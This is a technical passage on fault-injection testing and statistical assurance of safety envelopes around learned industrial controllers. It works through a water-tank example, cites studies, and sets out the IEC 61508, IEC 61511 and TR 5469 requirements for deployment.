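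A delay matters only if it comes between the danger and the response. Burken and colleagues report that commands on the F-15 took 50 to 63 milliseconds to travel from the network to the flight computer. This did not slow the floating limiter's response, because the limiter was in the flight computer and checked each command on arrival. A monitor on the far side of a slow link would respond later.

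Calculations based on a perfect model can also hide delays. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested a monitor on a mobile robot under fault injection. Looking one step ahead was enough when the simulator used the same equations as the monitor. The researchers then measured how far ahead the monitor needed to look in a simulator that included effects those equations left out. Experiments on a real robot gave a similar answer.

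### Replaying ordinary commands

Sending the most dangerous command tests whether the switch is fast enough, but many real mistakes look like normal operation. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) imitated a self-driving car that fails to see an obstacle. They recorded the learned driving system's actions on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present. They gave each design they compared the same faulty commands, so any difference in the outcome came from the safeguards.

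One design used a separate obstacle detector and braked to a full stop whenever the learned system missed something nearby. The researchers' new design also used the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. It braked for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only released the accelerator for one in the next lane. They ran each combination ten times in a driving simulator:

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: runs that finished the route |
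|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Full stop for any nearby obstacle | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Braking that depends on the lane | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane, so that experiment measured nuisance trips. Both situations had to be tested because the first experiment alone would have made the two safeguards look equally good. Neither safeguarded car finished the route when the obstacle was in its own lane, because the run ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulator, the safety layer reported the obstacle to a route planner instead of braking immediately, and the car finished in 29 of 39 runs.

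The results are narrow because they assume that the sensors work, the obstacles do not move and the lane estimate is correct. The last assumption matters most, because the safety layer now relies on part of the system it is supposed to guard. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the lane estimate does not depend on obstacle detection, and a car with a wrong lane estimate is unsafe anyway. They also calculate how errors in both affect the probability of failure. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error alone causes a failure, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle alone causes one, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error also causes an error in the safety layer. The probability of failure is *f*₁ with the simpler safeguard and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the new one. If the three values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the probability rises from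 20% to 56%.

Both estimates come from the same neural network and the same camera and laser data, so a single fault could plausibly corrupt both. The experiments did not inject such a fault. If a plant's monitor uses any output of the learned controller to avoid nuisance trips, the plant's fault-injection tests should include false values of that output.

Engineers could record the tank controller's commands on a normal day and replay them with the outlet partly blocked. With an inflow of 0.02 m³/s and an outflow of 0.01 m³/s, the level rises by 0.005 m/s, so a trip at 2.92 m leaves 16 seconds. The replay realistically tests whether the monitor notices the problem, but a fully open inlet is a harder test of speed.

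### Faults in the switch itself

The switch can fail too. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says a safety case has to examine the sensors, power, processors, memory and communication links that the two controllers share.

A failed monitor is easy to overlook because a working monitor also takes no action while the tank is safe. A common remedy is a heartbeat, a signal the monitor sends every second. If three in a row are missing, a separate relay closes the inlet. Engineers should test this by stopping the monitor's whole program, then by freezing only the part that decides whether to trip. If another part of the program sends the heartbeat, the signal will continue during the second fault and the relay will not close the inlet.

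**Lost communication** can leave the valve fully open even if the monitor trips immediately. A spring that closes the valve when the signal disappears prevents this. The test is to unplug the cable while the valve is open and time how long it takes to shut. Napolitano and colleagues treated failures of the data link and the network's computer as reasons to return to the conventional control laws.

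A fallback that fails when it is needed may have been broken for months. Engineers can simulate this failure by cutting the fallback's power, then force a trip and check whether a separate shut-off valve closes. The timing is tight. If the software waits the full 7 seconds for the inlet to close before triggering the shut-off valve, which takes another 3 seconds, the level reaches 3.0 m even from a trip at 2.90 m. If the software instead checks half a second after the command whether the inlet has started to move, the whole sequence takes 7.5 seconds, and a trip at 2.92 m is just low enough to keep the level below 3.0 m.

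The original fault should also stay active after the switch. In the simulations by Napolitano and colleagues, returning to the conventional control laws removed the simulated damage, so the fallback never ran with the damage present.

**A wound-up integrator** can make a healthy fallback do the opposite of what it should. Suppose the fallback is a PID loop with a target of 2.5 m, *K*₁ = 0.05, *K*₂ = 0.0001 and *K*₃ = 0. It calculates its output in the background while the learned controller holds the level at 2.3 m for an hour. The error of 0.2 m adds 0.0001 × 0.2 × 3,600 = 0.072 m³/s to the integral term, nearly twice the inlet's maximum flow. If the level then surges to 2.92 m and the monitor trips, the proportional term subtracts only 0.021 m³/s. The fallback therefore opens the inlet fully, and the integral would take many minutes to shrink enough for the inlet to close.

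A four-minute test would miss this defect because the integral term would grow by only about 0.005 m³/s. Engineers need to simulate a long period of normal operation before forcing the trip. The usual remedy is to stop the integral from accumulating while another controller is in charge and set it to a safe value at the handover.

**Chattering**, or rapid switching between the two controllers, is worst if the learned controller regains control as soon as the level drops below the trip level. Suppose the controller keeps requesting full inflow, the projection has failed, and each handover takes 7 seconds in either direction. The level swings between 2.85 and 2.99 m every 28 seconds, so the valve opens about 3,000 times a day. If control returns only when the level has fallen to 2.70 m, the valve still opens 1,200 times a day. Stopping the switching requires a limit on the number of trips.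 For example, the fallback can stay in control after the second trip in an hour until a person resets the system.

Napolitano and colleagues simulated a similar sequence. The pilot engaged the network's control laws at 15, 30 and 50 seconds. Each time, the monitor switched back to the conventional control laws after the control surfaces moved excessively, but nothing stopped the pilot from engaging the network's laws again. The pilot did so at 60 seconds and added simulated damage at 70. The monitor removed the damage at 75 seconds and returned to the conventional laws shortly afterwards.

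Returning control to the learned controller can be unsafe even after a long wait, because a normal level does not prove that the controller has recovered. While the fallback is in charge, the level may be normal only because the software is ignoring the learned controller's requests. Napolitano and colleagues used separate checks for entering and leaving the experimental mode. On the F-15, engaging the network with simulated damage took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved and verified each selection. The pilot had three ways to switch it off, which was much easier.

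Engineers can test the tank's return from the fallback to the learned controller by leaving the fully open command active in the background, letting the fallback bring the level down to 2.5 m, and then requesting the return. The software should compare the controller's current request with the present inflow and refuse to switch back. Engineers should repeat the test with a normal request but a frozen gauge, since the level would again look safe.

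## How much does a passed campaign prove?

Suppose the tank's envelope handles all 300 faults in a campaign. This result puts an upper limit on the envelope's failure probability, provided the injected faults resemble the ones the plant will have. It doesn't show that the probability is zero, because an envelope that fails on average once in every 500 faults has a better than even chance of handling all 300.

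### From clean runs to a failure probability

Let *p* be the probability that the envelope fails in a randomly chosen run. It then passes one run with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, a clean campaign becomes less likely. The usual bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

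The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. Halving the bound takes twice as many runs.

| Runs, all passed | Failure probability is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 37 | 7.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% confidence level means that an envelope whose true failure probability is above the bound would pass such a campaign less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that a particular envelope's failure probability is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what engineers knew about the envelope beforehand.

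When some runs fail, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/*n* for one failure and 6.3/*n* for two. In the NRC's feedwater campaign, for example, neither processor detected one of the 1,493 valid faults. The observed rate is 0.07%, and the bound would be 0.32% if the researchers had drawn the faults at random. (They injected ten values into each variable, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

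A campaign can also reject a good envelope. Suppose the target is a failure probability below 1%, and the true value is 0.5%. The envelope meets the target but has only a 22% chance of passing 300 runs without a failure. Engineers who expect an occasional failure can instead allow one in about 470 runs. Passing this test also shows a failure probability below 1%, provided they chose the rule before the first run.

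All these figures hold only if the runs are independent, with each run's fault and plant conditions drawn at random. A deterministic simulator gives the same result every time it repeats a run, so simulating one gauge fault 300 times under the same conditions provides no more evidence than simulating it once. Three hundred readings from one run also can't be counted as 300 tests, because the level at one second largely determines the level at the next.

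### Weighting by how often each fault occurs

Campaigns rarely contain faults in the proportions a plant will see, because engineers want enough runs of each type to learn something. Suppose they inject 100 sensor faults, of which the envelope mishandles 2, and 100 actuator faults, of which it mishandles 10. The overall rate is 12 in 200, or 6%. But if maintenance records show that 80% of the plant's real faults occur in sensors and 20% in actuators, the expected failure rate is

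0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

Weighting can also make a result worse. At a plant where actuators cause 60% of the faults, the same 200 runs give 6.8%.

The weights are uncertain too, which engineers tend to forget because they look up the shares rather than measuring them in the campaign. If the 80% and 20% come from only ten recorded faults, eight in sensors and two in actuators, the true share of actuator faults could plausibly be as high as 51%. The weighted rate would then be back at 6%. Fault sizes also need weights. A campaign in which half the gauge errors exceed 0.10 m will greatly overstate the risk at a plant where errors that large are rare.

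Engineers multiply the fraction of failed responses by the number of relevant faults a year to get a yearly failure rate. With two such faults a year and 1% of responses failing, the expected rate is 0.02 failures a year, or one in 50 years. The chance of at least one failure over a 20-year plant life is about 33%. If 3.6% of responses fail, the rate is 0.072 a year, or one failure about every 14 years.

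Drawing on industrial safety standards, Hess and colleagues split this calculation into four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, and the probabilities that it leads to a critical event, that the system cannot control the event, and that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. Suppose the tank has two faults a year, half of them threaten an overflow, the envelope fails in 1% of those, and one overflow in ten injures someone. That gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 injuries a year.

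The factors must have matching denominators. If the denominator of the 1% already includes faults that stayed dormant, such as a gauge that froze while the level was steady, multiplying by one half would account for them twice and make the plant look twice as safe as it is.

### A learned controller in a beverage plant

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control* (González-Potes, Felix-Cuadras and colleagues, 2025) describes a rare case of action projection in a working factory. The controller, at VivaWild Beverages in Colima, Mexico, cleans production equipment by pumping acid, caustic solution, sanitiser and water through the pipes. One trained policy controls the inlet pump and another controls the outlet pump, each choosing from five speeds. The flow must be at least 1.5 litres a second, because slower flow can leave bacteria behind, and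 the tank must hold between 100 and 200 litres.

Action projection enforces the flow and volume limits. During training, the researchers tightened the limits by 20%, and a policy advanced to the next stage only after 500 simulated episodes without a violation. In the plant, a separate hardware circuit can stop the pumps if the software fails.

The researchers report no violations in more than 37 stress tests between August and November 2025, and none in routine production since July. They give detailed results for one test on each of three cleaning circuits:

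| Circuit | Tests | Length of the detailed test | Disturbances | Volume in the detailed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tank | 15 | 8.1 min | Valve changes | 139–166 L |
| Mixing vessel | 12 | 11.2 min | Changes in pump coordination and recirculation | 135–178 L |
| Pasteuriser | 10 | 10.2 min | An auxiliary pump, and pumps switching on and off | 133–180 L |

These disturbances are demanding but ordinary. The stress tests in the plant did not include a frozen level sensor, a saturated pump or a lost message, although the abstract mentions sensor failures and equipment degradation, and the last stage of simulated training included rare faults. In the detailed tests, the volume never came within 20 litres of a limit. González-Potes and colleagues don't report how often the projection changed a command, so the controller may have stayed within the limits with little or no help from the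 projection.

The tests were also not independent. The researchers repeated each one under identical disturbances and showed that the results were reproducible. For example, the volume's relative variation averaged 2.8% across the storage-tank tests, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. If all 37 tests had been random and independent, the failure probability for disturbances of this kind would be below 7.8%. If each circuit's repeats count as one test, there are only three tests, and the bound is 63%. The appropriate bound is somewhere between the two, since temperature and sensor noise varied between repeats. The researchers ran no tests with sensor faults, so there is no bound for those.

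The production record is longer, but its size is unclear. The paper gives 1,769 both as the number of one-second samples in the three detailed tests and as the number of cleaning cycles in six months. At the stated four to six cycles a day, six months would contain roughly 740 to 1,100 cycles, so the cycle count is probably a mistake. Even 740 independent cycles without a violation would show only that fewer than 0.4% of ordinary cycles have one, which still allows seven violations a year at five cycles a day.

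A violation of the flow limit would also probably have gone unnoticed. The researchers installed flow meters for the tests and then removed them, because sensors in contact with the cleaning fluid corrode and can harbour bacteria. In production, only a level sensor and data from the pump drives remain. The flow averaged about 2.0 litres a second during the tests, so a pump that had lost a quarter of its effectiveness could bring it down to the limit unmeasured. A violation of the volume limit would be visible only if the level sensor was right.

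The study is therefore good evidence that the controller regulates the tank well through routine disturbances, but weak evidence about the safety envelope. The plant would be a convenient place to test the envelope further. According to González-Potes and colleagues, the software repeats the last valid reading when one sample is missing, stops the pumps after three communication failures in a row, and shuts down if the control program hangs for five seconds. Engineers could trigger each of these responses with water in the pipes instead of chemicals. They could also freeze the level reading at 150 litres. If the inflow then exceeded the outflow by 0.5 litres a second, the tank would reach its upper limit in 100 seconds. Three hundred such ten-minute runs would take 50 hours.

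### Faults that differ from the plant's own

A mismatch between injected and real faults limits what any number of runs can show. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound for a monitor whose alarm threshold engineers set using example faults:

probability of a missed fault ≤ *δ* + 1/(*N* + 1) + *D*

Here *δ* is the miss rate the engineers aim for, *N* is the number of examples, and *D* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the example faults and its probability under the real faults. With *δ* = 5%, 99 examples and *D* = 0, the bound is 6%. If half the examples are sensor faults and half are actuator faults, while the plant's own faults split 80 to 20, *D* is at least 0.3 and the bound rises to at least 36%. Adding examples shrinks only the middle term, which is already 1%.

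This bound is pessimistic because it allows for the monitor missing every fault that the examples underrepresent. If engineers know the real proportions of faults, they can get a much more precise estimate by weighting the results to match. Otherwise, the distance is a reason to spend the next month studying maintenance records instead of doing more runs.

Weighting cannot account for a fault that nobody listed, because its weight in the campaign is zero. Suppose 10% of the plant's real faults are of kinds missing from the list, and the envelope might fail on all of them. If the campaign bounds the failure rate for listed faults at 1%, the overall bound is 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. Ten times as many runs would lower the overall bound only to about 10.1%.

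Engineers can estimate the share of faults missing from the list by comparing it with faults that occurred after they wrote it. If the next 60 faults at similar plants all match an entry, fewer than about 5% of faults are of unlisted kinds, by the same formula as before. Listing effects instead of causes also helps. An engineer may never think of a wasp's nest in the gauge's vent pipe, but a test in which the gauge reads 0.08 m low covers the nest if that is its effect.

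### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can run 3,000 tests overnight, but the results apply to the simulated plant, not necessarily the real one. Varying the simulator's settings partly addresses this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a check on the region from which a fallback controller should be able to recover. The researchers sampled the region's edge in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no state wrongly classified as safe, but noted that such sampling "cannot provide an absolute guarantee".

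A small variation can make the envelope look very robust. Varying the tank's outflow by 5% raises the peak level only from 2.90 m to 2.905 m, but sediment that halves the outflow raises it to 2.95 m. Varying parameters also cannot reveal an effect the equations leave out. González-Potes and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator simplified or omitted pump wear, changes in the fluid's viscosity with temperature, and valve hysteresis, in which a valve's position depends on the direction it came from. Their controller kept 85% to 92% of its simulated performance in the plant. That is encouraging for everyday control, but an average over ordinary operation is weak evidence of how well the simulator predicts a peak near a limit.

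Repeating some of the runs on real equipment measures the error directly. A failure in the plant is either one the simulator would also have shown or one it would have missed, so the plant's failure probability is at most the simulated failure probability plus the probability of a miss. Suppose 3,000 random simulated runs all pass, and engineers repeat 60 of them, chosen at random, on the real tank. If those pass too, the first bound is 0.1% and the second is 4.9%, which gives a total of 5.0%. (The confidence in the sum is at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong.)

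The 60 real runs alone would have given a bound of 4.9%. By this strict reckoning, the simulation does not improve the bound, however many runs it contains. It is useful for finding defects cheaply before the real tests and for testing faults too dangerous to inject in a plant.

Engineers learn more from comparing the peak levels in real and simulated runs than from comparing only whether the runs passed. If the real peak is sometimes 2 cm above the simulated one, they should not accept any simulated run that peaks within 2 cm of overflowing. They should also look for a pattern in the differences, as the F-15 engineers did when pitching motions died away more slowly in flight than in simulation.

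### Runs chosen by search, and campaigns repeated until they pass

A search for dangerous faults gives no failure rate, because it can find 20 failures in 100 runs of an envelope that would mishandle one real fault in 1,000. (A search that records the probability with which it picks each run is an exception, since engineers can use those probabilities to correct the estimate.)

The simplest answer is for engineers to search for failures and repair what they find, then freeze the design and draw a new random sample for the estimate. The random runs can also reveal new kinds of failure, as they did in the EAST comparison.

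The new sample must be one the designers have not used. If they adjust the monitor's thresholds until it handles a particular set of 300 faults, its success on those faults results from the adjustment, and the 1% bound no longer applies.

Repeating the whole campaign creates a similar problem. An envelope with a failure probability of 1% passes 300 random runs about 5% of the time. If engineers make a small change after each failed campaign, and none of the changes lowers the failure probability, the chance that at least one of ten campaigns passes is about 40%. A record of only the successful campaign would hide the failed attempts. Reviewers therefore need the results of every attempt, with an explanation of each repair and a test showing that it removed the failure.

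### Monitor errors and deliberate attacks

Engineers can measure the monitor's errors and calculate the risk from them, instead of recording only whether the tank overflowed. Kaczmarek took this approach in a 2026 article in *Neurocomputing*. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with measured rates of missed dangers and false alarms and a measured distribution of detection delays. The article uses these measurements to derive an upper bound on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

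Suppose the tank's monitor misses 5 of 1,000 random faults and trips too late in another 15. The failure rate is 2%, so with two faults a year, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If engineers later fit a faster valve, some of the 15 late trips will become early enough. Engineers can recalculate the risk if they recorded the delays, but not if they recorded only passes and failures.

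The calculation needs the whole distribution of delays because the average can be safe even when some delays are not. Suppose the tank has 8 seconds to spare. One monitor always takes 4 seconds, while another takes 2 seconds in 90% of cases and 22 seconds in the rest. Both average 4 seconds, but the second is too late for one fault in ten.

A bound on the failure rate does not cover a deliberate attack. Al-Eryani points out that a risk bound works when errors occur at some rate, whereas an attacker chooses them. An envelope that fails for one fault in 3,000 meets a 0.1% bound, but an attacker who discovers that fault can use it to cause the failure every time. Engineers therefore need a claim that is not a failure rate, such as "the tank does not overflow whatever one false sensor reports". They can support it with a proof or a worst-case search, and they can make the attack harder by restricting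 access to the sensors.

### Retesting after retraining

Retraining changes the learned controller, so results that depended on the old one no longer apply. A new policy may hold the tank at 2.85 m where the old one kept it at 2.4 m. The same gauge fault then occurs when the level is closer to the limit, even though the envelope has not changed.

Some results still hold after a policy is retrained, and *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) states the conditions mathematically. The generator is whatever proposes the actions, such as a trained policy. The paper assumes a design-time certificate, a safety argument covering the fallback, whose probability of being invalid is at most *η* for every generator in a specified class. It also uses limits on the error rate of the component that checks actions, and those limits must hold for any history of states the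 generators could produce. The paper's bound still applies to a retrained policy if that policy belongs to the class. The paper takes the certificate as given, although obtaining it is the difficult part.

For the tank, the switching test with a fully open command meets this standard, as do measurements of the valve's closing time and the network's delay. Engineers have to repeat any run in which the learned controller was in charge, including the runs used to count nuisance trips and estimate the weighted failure rate.

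A campaign of 300 half-hour runs on real control hardware takes more than six days, so it can't be repeated for every version of a controller that retrains every night, as the Google and Trane cooling software did. Operators must either retrain less often or rely only on tests and proofs that hold for any policy. In both cases, they must know which version is running. González-Potes and colleagues keep a register that links each trained version to its training data and validation certificate, and their system allows only certified versions into production.

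### Failure rates too low to test

For the most critical systems, the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate with any practical amount of testing. Rushby's *Reliability of Monitored Systems* gives the example of aircraft flight control, where the probability of failure must be below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one test rig or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

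Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such rates. They also examined two possible ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from the pattern of failures found and repaired during testing, but they found that these models still require excessive testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that one version's mistake does not matter. This works only if the versions fail independently, and experiments cannot justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

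Suppose the tank's monitor and a separate shut-off system each fail for 1% of faults. If the failures are independent, both systems fail for 0.01% of faults. But checking that figure by testing takes about 30,000 runs, as many as testing the pair as a single system without assuming independence. If the two share a power supply, the real figure could be close to 1%, and engineers who skip the check could miss this.

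Hess and colleagues describe the same obstacle for automated driving, where researchers have estimated that the necessary road tests would cover hundreds of millions of miles, partly because dangerous situations are varied and so rare that most miles include none.

Fault injection shortens testing because testers don't have to wait for faults to occur. At two faults a year, 3,000 injected faults represent 1,500 years of operation. If a plant will accept one overflow in 10,000 years, the envelope may mishandle at most one fault in 20,000, which takes 60,000 clean runs to show. A simulator can complete that many, but a single hardware rig would need more than three years at half an hour a run. A claim of one in 20,000 also requires the simulator, the fault list and the weights to be accurate to that level, and no plant's maintenance records are likely to be that good. The accuracy required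 of all three is far more achievable for a target of one failed response in 100.

### What a proof adds

Testing samples the possible runs, whereas a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. For example, the inductive argument for the tank covers every level up to 2.9 m and every request, which is more than any campaign could try. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two, using counterexamples from tests to correct the formal model and using the model to choose what to test.

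A proof can also remove the need to trust a component. In the usual Simplex design, engineers have to verify the fallback before it runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this step with checks during operation and proves the resulting design safe. In one case study, the design prevents collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

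Every such result depends on assumptions about the world outside the equations. The tank's guarantee, for example, no longer holds if the gauge sticks. Zheng and colleagues caution that a verified property of a model is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to the whole system's requirements and to assumptions about the system's surroundings.

Timing is a common assumption of this kind. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) studies vehicles that must keep a safe distance, and grades their situation by how soon it could become dangerous. The monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles in the "safer" grade before the vehicle breaks the distance rule, for one cycle in "safe", and for none in "unsafe". A monitor that checks too seldom can miss a change of grade and call the trusted controller too late. The time between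 checks must also be short enough for every speed and acceleration the vehicle may have. A proof can establish the longest acceptable interval, but engineers have to measure whether the installed computer meets it under heavy load.

Cao and colleagues tested their monitor for learned safety certificates on two systems whose certificates were known to be valid, and the alarm rates stayed below the theoretical limit. They warn that a low alarm rate does not establish that a certificate is valid. The system may not have entered the states in which the certificate is wrong while it was being monitored.

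*Reasoning about the Reliability* shows how to combine a tested component with one that engineers have analysed thoroughly. It considers two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex, and tests show that it fails with probability *p*_A when needed. Channel B is simple enough that engineers can plausibly claim it has no defects, and *p*_B is the probability that this claim is wrong. Given both values, the probability that the system fails when needed is at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

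The two probabilities can be multiplied here, although they could not be for two separately written programs, because whether channel B contains a defect is a fixed fact about its design and does not depend on which fault defeats channel A. The bound also allows for the worst case, in which a defective B fails every time A does.

On the tank, channel A could be the envelope and channel B a float switch that closes a separate shut-off valve. If the envelope mishandles 1% of faults and the engineers put the chance of a design error in the float switch at 5%, the bound is 0.05%, or one fault in 2,000. Showing that by testing alone would take 6,000 runs. However, the 5% is a judgement, and it covers only design errors. A well-designed float can still rust in place, so the engineers have to add the probability of a mechanical failure and keep testing the switch for as long as the plant runs.

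## What do standards and law require before deployment?

A plant's engineers may calculate that the envelope and a float switch together fail for one fault in 2,000, but industry standards limit how much of that protection they can claim in the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe enough to run. The two standards that matter most, both from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in every industry, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to process plants. Neither is a law, but regulators commonly treat them as a benchmark of good practice.

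The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on the new general requirements, which IEC lists as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) now sells contains the 2016 edition of the main part with a 2017 amendment.

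### Safety integrity levels

Both standards grade each safety function, such as shutting off the feed to an overfull tank, by its safety integrity level (SIL). If the plant needs the function at most once a year, the level depends on the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions in more frequent or continuous use, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
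|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A system's safety integrity level (SIL) depends on its failure probability, on how engineers specified, designed and checked it, and on how much redundant hardware it has. An envelope that handles 300 random faults without a failure has a failure probability below 1%, which is in the range for SIL 2, but this result cannot replace the other requirements.

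IEC 61508 offers some support for statistical evidence. Under an informative annex on software with a record of use, 300 failure-free demands are enough for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, and 3,000 are enough for SIL 3. The demands must be independent and match those the software will meet in service, and the testers must be able to detect every failure. The same conditions limit what a fault-injection campaign can prove.

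### Fault insertion and diagnostic coverage

IEC 61508 highly recommends fault injection, under the name "fault insertion testing", when the design needs diagnostic coverage of at least 90%. Engineers introduce or simulate faults in the safety system's hardware and document the response. If they leave this testing out, they must justify the decision.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic checks detect while the system is running:

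diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Suppose the tank's gauge freezes six times per million hours, develops a low bias three times and loses its signal once. If the software detects freezes and lost signals but not biases, the coverage is 7/10, or 70%. A campaign with equal numbers of each fault would give 67%.

A plant can become unsafe even when diagnostic coverage is high. A check that detects a frozen gauge after the tank has overflowed could still count towards the 70%, unless engineers include a deadline for detection in the test. Fault-handling coverage, the probability that the envelope keeps the plant safe after a fault, is therefore a stricter measure.

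The recommendation applies to safety systems. If a plant treats its envelope as ordinary control software and claims no safety credit for it, engineers can follow IEC 61508 without injecting faults into the projection or the monitor. According to IEC's summary of the hardware part, the third edition will add requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, but these also concern safety systems.

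### Why the envelope earns little credit

IEC 61511 separates the safety instrumented system from the basic process control system, which runs the plant from day to day. Unless engineers build the control system to the same standard, the safety system must be independent enough that a control failure cannot compromise it. The two may not share a device whose failure would both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The ISO 13577 series, which covers industrial furnaces, is stricter. It requires the protective system's sensors to be independent of process control, as quoted in the Czech database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh.

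An envelope that runs beside the learned controller is normally part of the control system. IEC 61511 allows engineers to claim some protection from that system, within three limits:

- The claimed reduction in risk can be no greater than a factor of 10, unless the layer meets the standard's requirements for safety systems.
- If the control system caused the danger, at most one of its other functions can count as a protection layer. If something else caused it, at most two can count.
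- Each layer must be sufficiently independent of the original cause and of the other layers.

The tank's envelope often fails the last condition. It gets no credit for protecting against a frozen gauge or a stuck inlet valve, because its layers share that gauge and valve. A monitor with its own gauge, processor and shut-off valve could be credited with a risk reduction factor of 10. To claim a higher factor, engineers have to build and maintain the monitor as a safety system.

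The amount of credit determines how good the separate shutdown system has to be. Suppose one fault a year threatens an overflow, and the plant accepts one overflow in 2,000 years:

| Credit for the envelope | Failure probability allowed for the shutdown system | Level needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | SIL 3 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.5% | SIL 2 |
| Factor of 100 | 5% | SIL 1 |

The last row shows what a campaign with a 1% failure bound might seem to justify if the two systems fail independently. The difference affects cost, because a SIL 3 function usually needs duplicate sensors and valves, and more testing.

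A learned controller with a good operating record, such as a year without trouble, still needs this protection. IEC 61511 does not allow engineers to assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

### Machine learning in safety systems

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely addresses machine learning. Its software part advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published more detailed, non-binding guidance in 2024 as the technical report TR 5469. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

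TR 5469 classifies a learned system by its use:

| Usage level | Role of the learned system | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in a safety system | A trained network decides when to shut off the feed |
| A2 | Works in a safety system without making its decisions | A trained program checks the shutdown gauge for faults |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system | A learned search chooses fault-injection tests |
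| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the shutdown system has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of segregation and behaviour control | An isolated program forecasts water demand |

A second scale measures how well existing methods can assure the technology. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods are known for class III. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models are more likely to be in class II or III.

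Most learned industrial controllers probably belong at level C of TR 5469, since the report's example of that level is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At level C, TR 5469 offers no accepted route for class III technology and allows only training completed during development. A controller that retrains every night would have to qualify for level D, where training can continue during operation.

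Developers have an incentive to claim level D because existing safety methods are then enough for any technology class. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) makes this claim for a system that advises operators, on the grounds that a separate conventional system performs emergency shutdowns. This is harder to argue for a controller that moves valves, because it can change how often the shutdown system has to act. Engineers can test part of the claim with fault injection, for example by crashing the learned controller or making it flood the network with messages, then checking that the shutdown system responds as quickly as before.

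In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, objects that the classification's usage levels do not reflect the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A learned controller on a water tank and one on a reactor could both be at level C, although their failures would have very different consequences.

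TR 5469 also describes designs that resemble the safety envelope. In one, a monitor switches to a conventional backup controller. In another, a supervisor restricts the learned system to a "safe envelope". TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can be so restrictive that the learned system merely imitates the limiter. It adds that such limits are usually unsuitable when a plant responds slowly, and suggests barrier functions instead. The monitor must act while the backup can still reach a safe state, which is the same requirement as staying within the recoverable set.

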